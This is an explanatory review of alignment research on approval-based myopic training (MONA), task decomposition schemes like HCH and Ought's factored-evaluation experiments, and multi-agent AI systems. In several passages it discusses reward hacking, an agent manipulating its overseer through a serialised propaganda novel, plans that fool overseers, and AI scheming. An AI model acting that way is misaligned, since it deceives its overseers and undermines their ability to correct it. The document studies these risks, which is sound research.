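An overseer can also learn from finished projects without looking at the outcome of the step they are judging. A person who has watched fifty companies fail will probably give better approvals as a result. This seems fairly safe if the projects belonged to other people. If the overseer keeps adjusting to the results of the agent's own plans, the arrangement moves towards the bottom of the table, because plans that fooled everyone will have raised the overseer's opinion of similar plans.

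### Steps that nobody would have approved

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA stops an agent from learning excellent strategies that people cannot understand, as well as harmful ones. Their example is Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move, because the overseer would not see its value in time. Partly for this reason, they advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of that time, whose hacks people could still find and correct.

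Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was too pessimistic. The commentators found the move odd but did not dismiss it, and Lee Sedol thought about it for a long time. Some openings discovered by Go programs are better examples, since human players see why they work only after following the play for about ten moves, which is still a small part of a game of around 200. Lindner agreed that a team of experts who debated Move 37 might have approved it, and that MONA might play well above the level of the best humans while still missing some exceptional moves.

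Filan suggested measuring how much performance is lost by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval, based on the amateur's judgement of each position, and seeing how far the program could surpass the amateur. This would fairly test whether approval can provide foresight, but Go would be an easy test in other respects because its rules never change and the overseer could have learned from thousands of finished games.

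*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Carlsmith on whether AI systems might pretend to share their developers' aims, gives a more ordinary example. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI adviser for a plan, then for each next step as events unfold. The adviser optimises only for the reward you give each suggestion as soon as you read it. If you can recognise a good next step, the adviser's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. It gets you to a distant goal that you could not have reached alone, without optimising for that goal itself.

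The example works only if good steps are easier to recognise than to find, and how much easier matters a great deal. Suppose that one in ten plausible steps is good, that you approve 90 per cent of the good ones and that you also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones. Of the steps you approve, the share that are good is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the project needs twelve good steps in a row, you have about one chance in 4,000 of getting them. If you approve only 1 per cent of the bad steps, the share of approved steps that are good rises to 91 per cent, and the chance of twelve in a row rises to 32 per cent. A project that can survive a few bad steps would have better odds. An adviser that searches for whatever you are likely to approve would do worse, because it would find more of the bad steps that you would mistakenly approve.

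Carlsmith notes that an adviser that can fool you will give you plans that look good but fail, which is better than giving you plans to seize power. He also assumes that the adviser cannot take control of the reward. He grants that the most important tasks may be too hard for people to check, and that developers may not be able to build an AI that cares only about immediate reward. He also grants that if they can, somebody could easily turn it into one that pursues long-term goals, and that an AI trained directly on long-term results might do better.

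### Ngo's objections and Shah's reply

Richard Ngo pressed this last objection in a 2020 essay against training agents on immediate approval. A supervisor who rewards outcomes needs only to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it, whereas a supervisor who rewards actions has to know in advance how each will contribute. AlphaGo's developers could reward the program for winning, and Ngo thought it would have taken years or decades longer to build if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. Similarly, when an agent sends an email, a supervisor in ordinary training can give no reward at first and wait for the reply, but one who gives only immediate approval must decide at once whether the email was good.

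Ngo also doubted that the method made agents safer. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, there is an ordinary reward that makes exactly the same behaviour optimal for an agent that looks ahead:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

Suppose an action has an approval of 10, the best action after it has an approval of 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $R$ is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The agent that looks ahead adds back 0.9 × 8 for the future, so it also values the action at 10. An agent might therefore make long-term plans under either kind of training, because planning helps it work out which actions the supervisor will approve.

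Ngo's most serious objection concerned manipulation. An agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade them, and they will reward the paragraph that leads to it. If they imagine it only vaguely, they are safe from the propaganda, but he thought they would then also be unable to supervise other detailed work. Supervising the construction of a rocket, for example, requires knowing months ahead which bolts it will need.

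Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with much of this. He accepted that approval is a handicap when people can specify the right reward, and that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. He mainly argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in a reward. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. A small error in the reward made this the best strategy, but a person asked to approve each turn of the boat would not have approved another circle.

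Shah also thought that the equivalence proved little. Approval already tells the agent how good each action is, and converting it into a reward for a far-sighted agent makes the agent work this out again. As for the handicap, somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward it. Ngo allowed for this too, writing that feedback on plans that take years or decades would have to involve predictions. He also wrote that his arguments applied less to agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. His case against approval is therefore strongest when results take minutes to months, and weakest for the slowest work.

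The MONA experiments give each of them some support. The hack that returned with the frozen decision-maker fits Ngo's warning that approval that closely tracks consequences brings back the problems of ordinary reward. The test-writing experiment fits Shah's view, since a rough judgement of each step was enough to get good programs without the hack. When Filan raised the example of the novel, Lindner conceded that manipulating the overseer could still be an optimal strategy under MONA. He argued that training was much less likely to find it, because each small move towards it would have to look good to the overseer on its own. Results from two-step tasks don't show whether this holds over a thousand steps, or for an agent that already knows how people react to propaganda.

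Ngo and Shah broadly agreed on where they differed. Ngo expected that a supervisor able to train a competitive agent would judge actions mainly by predicting their consequences, and he thought it would then be better to look at the real consequences. Shah thought that an overseer more capable than the agent could judge actions in other ways as well. He had in mind a person working with many AI assistants that each examine part of a plan, or listening to two AI systems argue over it, rather than one unaided person. If a team like this can judge a long plan much better than any of its members could alone, approval might work for plans that no single expert understands.

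## Splitting hard problems among people

When no member of a team fully understands a plan, the team can judge it only if the members can divide the work of judging. Each member must be able to assess one part without knowing everything about the other parts, and somebody must be able to combine those assessments into a judgment of the whole plan. An episodic agent that tackles a ten-year project as a series of short jobs depends on the same two conditions. The argument against episodic agents rests on the assumption that important work doesn't meet them.

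### When a task splits

Suppose a task has $n$ parts, and write $x_i$ for the option a worker chooses for part $i$. The task splits if judges who each see only one part can give it a score $J_i(x_i)$, and the value of the whole depends only on those scores:

$$V(x_1, \dots, x_n) = F\big(J_1(x_1), \dots, J_n(x_n)\big)$$

The function $F$ must never fall when one of the scores rises. If this holds, workers who each maximise their own score produce the best possible whole. Without this condition, a score could be a coded description of the entire part, and whoever combined the scores would have to do all the difficult thinking.

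Some tasks do not split, such as writing a program whose two halves must store dates the same way. Two workers each write one half, and each can use convention A or convention B. The first worker's half scores 6 with A and 5 with B, while the second worker's half scores 5 with A and 6 with B. If the conventions differ, the halves don't work together and the program is worthless. Workers judged separately will choose differently, the first A and the second B, although choosing the same convention would have scored 11 in total. Scoring each half more carefully would not help, because the right choice for the second worker depends on what the first chooses, so it can't be judged from the second half alone.

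A manager can solve the problem by telling both workers to use date convention A, and the rest of the work may then split well. But the manager has to know in advance that date conventions matter, and on an unfamiliar project people may not discover this until they try to join the halves. Interdependence can therefore delay feedback on a task that would otherwise provide it immediately.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, recommended in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that half of a software schedule be reserved for testing, and half of that for tests once all the components are available. Problems found at that stage are especially damaging because they appear just before the delivery date.

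Brooks distinguishes kinds of work by how much extra workers speed them up. People can divide wheat-reaping without talking to each other, so twice as many finish in half the time. Bearing a child takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned". Most software lies in between, because people can divide the work but have to keep coordinating. If every part needs coordinating with every other, $n$ workers form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that have to keep in touch, which is 45 pairs for ten workers and 4,950 for a hundred. Each newcomer also needs training. In one of Brooks's examples, a manager adds two people to a late three-person project. One of the original three spends a month training them, the team has to divide the work again, and the project finishes as late as it would have without them.

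How quickly a team can finish a task is separate from whether anyone can judge its parts individually. A mathematician may have to find the steps of a proof in order, but a checker can verify each step separately. In the program with mismatched dates, the workers can write the two halves at the same time, but nobody can judge either half alone.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

Some alignment researchers hoped that almost any hard problem could be split among people, because this would let them supervise AI systems on work too difficult for one person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) was partly motivated by delayed feedback. Its main example is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI trained to imitate human judgements would copy human mistakes, while training it on how transport systems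 turn out would require new data that take ten years to arrive.

They proposed a method called iterated amplification, which starts with a person and an untrained AI system.

1. The person takes a question, asks the AI several smaller questions and combines its answers into an answer to the original question.
2. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly.
3. The person repeats the process with the improved AI, which can now help with harder questions.

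At first the AI's answers are useless and the person works alone. The AI then learns to copy the person's simplest answers, so the person can answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for the AI. After many rounds, the AI should approximate the work of a very large team.

In the transport example, the person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to one about construction, which leads to a search for similar projects and their costs. Eventually this leads to questions that people can answer from records, including records of systems that took decades to build and run. Nobody has to wait ten years, but the final answer is still a forecast. It will be poor if no similar project exists or if the person never thinks to ask the most important question.

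Christiano and colleagues did not need efficient teamwork. If ten copies of the AI together do 10 per cent better than one, the AI can still learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, so Brooks's point about childbirth is no objection.

They tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question or combine the answers, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, a short program did all the splitting, and the researchers acknowledged that the tests did not show whether people can split real problems.

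Christiano had already described an idealised version of the team in a 2016 essay, reposted as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each Hugh answers what he can and splits what he can't, the questions get smaller until somebody can answer them. For instance, a Hugh who cannot prove a theorem might see that it would follow from three simpler results, and ask three copies to prove one each. Nobody does any work if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged.

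A commenter asked Christiano what such a tree could achieve with ten levels, if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, if people could also pass around references to material they had not read, but added that most people were less optimistic. The tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The commenter pointed out that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. No one in the tree would therefore understand the physics, and the understanding would have to exist in how the pieces of work fit together.

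### Reading and programming in small pieces

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to find out how well hard problems could be split among real people. It called the general idea factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes too.

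In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds to work on a small piece of a question before passing it on or splitting it further. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also concluded that the time limit had made people frantic, and that the test would be better if it instead limited how much each person could read and write.

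In a second, more loosely structured experiment, programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the problem before. 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four of them.

One of the players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so relay was probably less efficient, at least with inexperienced players. But nobody made a rigorous comparison, and the failures are only limited evidence against relay. The 281 attempts totaled about 47 hours, an average of 70 minutes per problem, and many solo programmers would not have finished in that time either. Ought also noted that some players could not have solved the problems under any conditions. In one case,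 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

The failure of the longest chain, which involved 41 players and almost seven hours of work, is harder to excuse. It was at least partly due to a mistake in one line of code. Each player inherited the mistake, and ten minutes was too short to understand such a large program well enough to find it. As strangers, the players also had no way of knowing how far to trust the code they received.

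One player later said that some problems were simple enough to grasp quickly, but others came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. The player sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading. Progress was best when a previous player had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

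A primality test is easy to split off because mathematicians settled long ago what it should do, and anyone can check whether it works. The bug in the 41-player chain couldn't be separated this way, because a player could recognise the line as wrong only by knowing both what the problem required and how the rest of the code worked.

### Splitting the judging instead

In 2019, Ought switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the evaluation of someone else's answers. *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Experts or AI systems can already answer many questions well, so there is little point in rebuilding their answers from tiny pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Comparisons between answers can also serve as a reward for training an AI, which makes splitting evaluation more relevant to an overseer who has to reward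 an episodic agent before the results are known.

In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read no more than 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six further questions, and for each one the experts again gave competing answers to a new judge, who could also ask questions. The experts could not misquote the review, so everyone could rely on the quotations.

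These trees of questions grew very large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. In response, Ought introduced a version in which the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree and accepted each other's answers everywhere else. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the approach worked reliably, and that playing to win was not enough to lead people to good strategies.

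The last published test was simpler. Ought (2020) took 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each one, an expert wrote a claim about the review that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then argued for the claim whether or not it was true. In the longer arguments, several smaller claims supported the main one, and short quotations supported each smaller claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

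Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. At least four people judged each step in the 49 longer arguments that Ought analysed. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
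| Single steps of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges caught nearly all the false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones. These figures are favourable because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. With this tuning, accuracy was 55 per cent even when judges had no argument to assess. With three other settings, accuracy on the longer arguments was 67, 59 and 55 per cent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the difference between short and longer arguments could easily be due to chance.

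Some mistakes show why the judging was hard to split up. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Anyone who had read the whole review would have known that these were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the page and no short quotation contained it. Similarly, a reviewer can convey over two paragraphs that a film is daring without writing a single sentence that proves it.

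Requiring every step to pass is a serious problem for longer arguments, because sound ones are rejected more often. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, independently of each other, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66 per cent of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep. If these branched as much as the two-level ones, each would have about 150 steps. For 90 per cent of sound arguments to pass, judges could then wrongly reject only about one sound step in 1,400. Following a single path avoids this, since judges would have to get only about five steps right, but it works only if the honest expert can find the path that leads to the flaw.

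Ought ended these experiments around the end of 2019 and then built a tool for forecasters. Years later, Wei Dai commented on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups.

### Wentworth's case against splitting

In a 2022 essay that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at splitting problems. He thought this was obvious before anyone ran an experiment, because anybody who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows it. He accepted that some problems split well, such as assembly-line work. But a safety strategy built on splitting has to work for every part of the problem, and for every part of those parts, so it may fail if there is a single part that nobody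 can split.

Wentworth thinks good ways to divide a problem are scarce. Once someone finds one, such as a standard component that any factory can make, many people can use it. But finding new ones is hard, and someone who could do it reliably could make a lot of money. He gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract and a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but Wentworth expects that a business owner who was also a legal expert would write a much better contract. He notes that centuries of commercial incentive have produced no general solution.

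He also cited the relay experiment. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem alone.

Dai replied that companies differ from HCH in two important ways. Their employees have different interests, and economists' standard explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on this. Employees are also expensive, whereas HCH is an imaginary tree of copies with unlimited free labour. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth had not explained why the problems of real companies would also arise in HCH despite these differences.

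Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the Covid pandemic, where the residents trusted one another completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They solved this by charging a fixed price per unit of infection risk, so everyone could see how bad an activity was for the others without discussing it. So part of the difficulty is knowing what other people know, and shared goals don't remove it. Dai thought that free labour might still remove it.

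Rohin Shah added that a good procedure for working together has to be found only once for copies of one AI, while a company has to teach its procedure to every employee. He was optimistic about a team of copies of himself, if they had time to develop a procedure that suited them. Before anyone played, Shah had predicted that ten-minute relay would be more than 50 times slower than working alone on one of the problems. He did not regard its failure as evidence against splitting in general, and said he would have been significantly more hopeful with 30 minutes per person.

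Wentworth imagined a problem that a team of copies might have, in which somebody far down the tree ignores their question and sends up an urgent, persuasive message instead. More persuasive messages travel further up, whether or not they are true. In a big enough tree, the message that reaches the top could be extremely persuasive even if everyone in the tree was honest. When a commenter raised a similar possibility about HCH in 2018, Christiano agreed that somebody would have to rule it out.

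Others objected that groups achieve things that individuals cannot, as large companies do. Wentworth replied that what matters is whether a group can succeed without any one person doing a large share of the thinking. For example, an engineer who had designed complex devices said that ten people could build something better than any of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, which nobody would have found without knowing about both. The engineer thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

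Wentworth is right that some problems don't split, as the two date conventions prove. The experiments add little support for his stronger claim that splitting cannot work as a general method. Ought described its early sessions as exploratory, meant to improve its methods rather than to provide substantial evidence either way. Because they gave small groups of mostly inexperienced people tasks that Shah remembered as deliberately hard, a failure could have had many causes, though a success would have been impressive.

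### Restricted context and delayed feedback

None of these experiments involved delayed feedback. The Project Euler website confirmed a correct answer immediately, and the experts who wrote the claims about films had already read the reviews. Ought instead restricted context, meaning how much of the problem each person could see or had time to take in.

An episodic agent may not have that restriction. In a one-hour episode, it might read a project's whole record, including everything its predecessors tried, and still have most of the hour left to work. It is more like one of the engineer's ten colleagues than a judge with 650 characters. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that episodic agents would fail at long projects, and a success would have been equally weak evidence that they could handle late results.

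The relay does suggest one difficulty that episodic agents would share. Ought found that a group did well only if players stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves and spent some of their time helping the next player, for instance by tidying the notes or restating the problem more simply. People usually needed several attempts to learn this. A strictly episodic agent would have no reason to help the next one unless somebody rewarded that help before the episode ended. An overseer could do this by giving the notes to a fresh copy of the agent and checking whether it could carry on, as long as the test was quick enough to finish within the episode.

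Splitting a task also does not by itself shorten the delay before feedback. Tree-planting splits easily into choosing a species, choosing a site and digging a hole, but the hole is the only part anyone can judge the same afternoon. Splitting helps with delay only if it replaces a question nobody can answer yet with questions people can answer now. For example, the cost of a railway might be split into questions that the records of earlier projects can answer. For a new kind of project, one of the smaller questions may still contain the hardest part of the original.

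The premise that important slow work does not split is therefore still open. To refute it for a particular kind of work, an episodic agent's developers need to divide that work into pieces the size of a safe episode and judge each piece early and reasonably accurately. This is less than Wentworth's opponents needed, which was for every problem to split. Looking for such divisions with human volunteers is slow, as the two-month tree showed, but copies of a language model could work through 195 assignments in minutes.

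## Splitting work among AI models

The first large test of splitting work among copies of a language model used novels. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, although it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time and the books averaged more than 100,000. A simple program cut each book into passages. GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

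People compared pairs of summaries, and their choices set the reward. They judged each summary only against the text GPT-3 had received, which was a passage or a list of shorter summaries. Reading the whole book for each judgement would have cost over 50 times as much. Each summary was also its own episode, so a summary of chapter three earned no reward for making the final summary better. This was close to how developers might train an episodic agent on a long project.

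The researchers tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020. Readers gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries and a 5 to just over 15 per cent, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Given only this passage, GPT-3 described it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where a detail becomes important only at the end, and with resentment that builds through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary.

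Current models can read an entire novel at once, which should prevent mistakes like the false proposal. Reading everything at once wouldn't help with a research project, because the later stages haven't happened yet.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured how much worse a model performs when it answers subquestions in isolation. They gave one of Anthropic's models 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways: thinking step by step, writing and answering subquestions in one continuous text, and answering each subquestion in a separate call that did not include the original question. They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test they planted a mistake in the reasoning, and in another the user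 suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in isolation | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Without any written reasoning, the model scored 79.7 per cent, so isolating the subquestions lost about two thirds of the gain from reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the missing context. Isolation also made the final answer depend more on the written steps, which helps an overseer find a faulty step but makes one wrong subanswer more likely to ruin the result. The study used a single model from 2023, and the size of the trade-off may have changed since.

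### A million moves by vote

Voting can make it helpful to split a long task into more steps, even when one wrong step can ruin the whole task. The best demonstration is a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $D$ disks takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. Models that wrote out the whole solution could handle five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but nearly always failed on much taller stacks. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models' failures on a version of the puzzle fitted a build-up of small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning.

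Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves to solve, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for every move. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had been returned $k$ more times than any other.

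Suppose each call is right with probability $p$, and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that all $s$ moves are right is then

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

If each call is 99.9 per cent reliable, one call per move has practically no chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The table shows what would be needed for a 95 per cent chance of a perfect solution.

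| Reliability of each call | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

MAKER required a lead of three votes for each move and solved the puzzle without an error. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

The calls have to be short for this to work. With 99 per cent reliability on each move, a 1,000-move answer would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so the calls would almost never produce matching correct answers. By the paper's formula, splitting the puzzle into 1,000-move blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as splitting it into single moves.

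Voting also fails if the calls make the same mistakes. If one move in 100,000 misled every call, the solution would contain about ten errors, no matter how many votes MAKER collected. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves and found none that went wrong both times. MAKER also threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these often came from faulty reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that, given enough samples, many short calls beat one agent that thinks for longer if the rate at which the calls fail together is lower than the error rate at which the single agent stops improving with more thinking.

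The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. The next worker can get almost everything it needs to know about the previous half a million moves from the positions of the disks. The strategy leaves exactly one right move, and a program can compare two answers character by character. Later events can't make a right move wrong. Two good opening paragraphs for a grant proposal, by contrast, would not match, and their value depends on the pages that follow. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy so they could test whether models could carry out a plan without also testing whether they could find one.

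### Teams and single agents

Most work isn't divided so neatly in advance, so a team of agents has to divide it themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and similar computing budgets for teams and single agents. In the simplest kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without checking them. The other three had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The table shows the percentage by which the teams' average scores differed from the single agents'.

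| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis splits well because several agents can follow different leads at once without waiting for each other. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the list of available blocks to another and the crafting to a third. Every agent could already see the list, and the messages between agents used computation that the single agent spent on the task.

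Kim and colleagues also report that unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by poor coordination. The teams actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The software and command-line results are less certain than the rest because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

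Later comparisons have mostly favoured single agents over teams given the same resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal amounts of thinking, single agents matched or beat the teams unless something made it hard for the single agents to use their context. *PACE* (2026) pools 360 comparisons between teams and single models allowed several attempts. The teams scored about five points lower on average and did better in 24 per cent of the comparisons. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team using two to three times as much computation as a single agent only tied with it on simulated household chores.

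Teams look better on tasks that a single agent rarely solves. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared 100 agents working alone with ten separate teams of ten. The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of 12 tasks. On one task, translating a difficult theorem into computer-checkable form, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. But picking the best team requires a way to score the results. Much as Brooks would have predicted, one team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

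A likely reason is that agents notice some dependencies and miss others. *SquidAgent* (2026) observes that a model dividing a job usually records which part needs another part's output but overlooks shared names, formats and design decisions. A single agent settles these as it works. With separate agents, two halves of a program may handle dates differently, and adding agents creates more opportunities for such mismatches.

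### Large teams and proof checkers

The largest teams have worked on mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, which the agents formalised by writing out every step in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the logic. According to Anthropic, the finished proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

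Lean lets agents divide such a proof cleanly. Suppose theorem C follows from theorems A and B. One agent can write exact statements of A and B, mark them as unproved, and prove C from them. Lean then confirms that C follows. Other agents can prove A and B at the same time by any method, because the proof of C depends only on the statements of A and B. Each agent learns whether its proof is correct as soon as Lean has checked it, even if the rest of the project is weeks from completion.

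But the first attempts failed, even though the agents had Lean from the start. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project recovered when they moved to Prove2Me, a platform from a group that includes researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of all the statements and their dependencies, so agents can see what still needs a proof. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work. The players in Ought's relay had tried to keep track of their work with shared notes.

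People gave little mathematical direction during the run. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, occasionally sent instructions about priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. Mathematicians had contributed more beforehand by writing and simplifying the proof that the agents followed. Lean can verify that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. The agents used all but 800 of the roughly 30,300 theorems they proved, which would be remarkable for a team without a proof to follow. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job, thinks the result teaches nothing about mathematics itself but a lot about formalisation.

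The Fermat project had a finished human proof to divide, but there was none for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof took about 88 hours, and the successful group had around 10,000 agents.

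OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the question to different groups of agents instead of cutting the problem into 10,000 pieces. Some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it breaks down. Agents could message others in their group. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in which the fluid has no friction, the staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used another AI system to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars.

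In OpenAI's account, Lean appears only after the agents had found the proof. Formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours. During the search, the agents apparently had to judge for themselves which unfinished ideas were promising. The process was not fully automatic, because people chose the problems, moved the agents and arranged the exchange of ideas. The result shows that a large team can solve a hard problem that nobody has divided in advance. It is weaker evidence that an episodic agent could contribute to such a team, because somebody would have to recognise a useful half-formed idea in time to reward it.

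### Software that agents extend themselves

A program can pass every test today and still be badly designed for what its users will want next year. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with 36 programming projects of three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. In one project, an agent writes a tool that searches Python code. Later stages add other programming languages and searches based on a program's structure, so an agent that builds Python's rules into every part of the tool will have to rewrite much of it.

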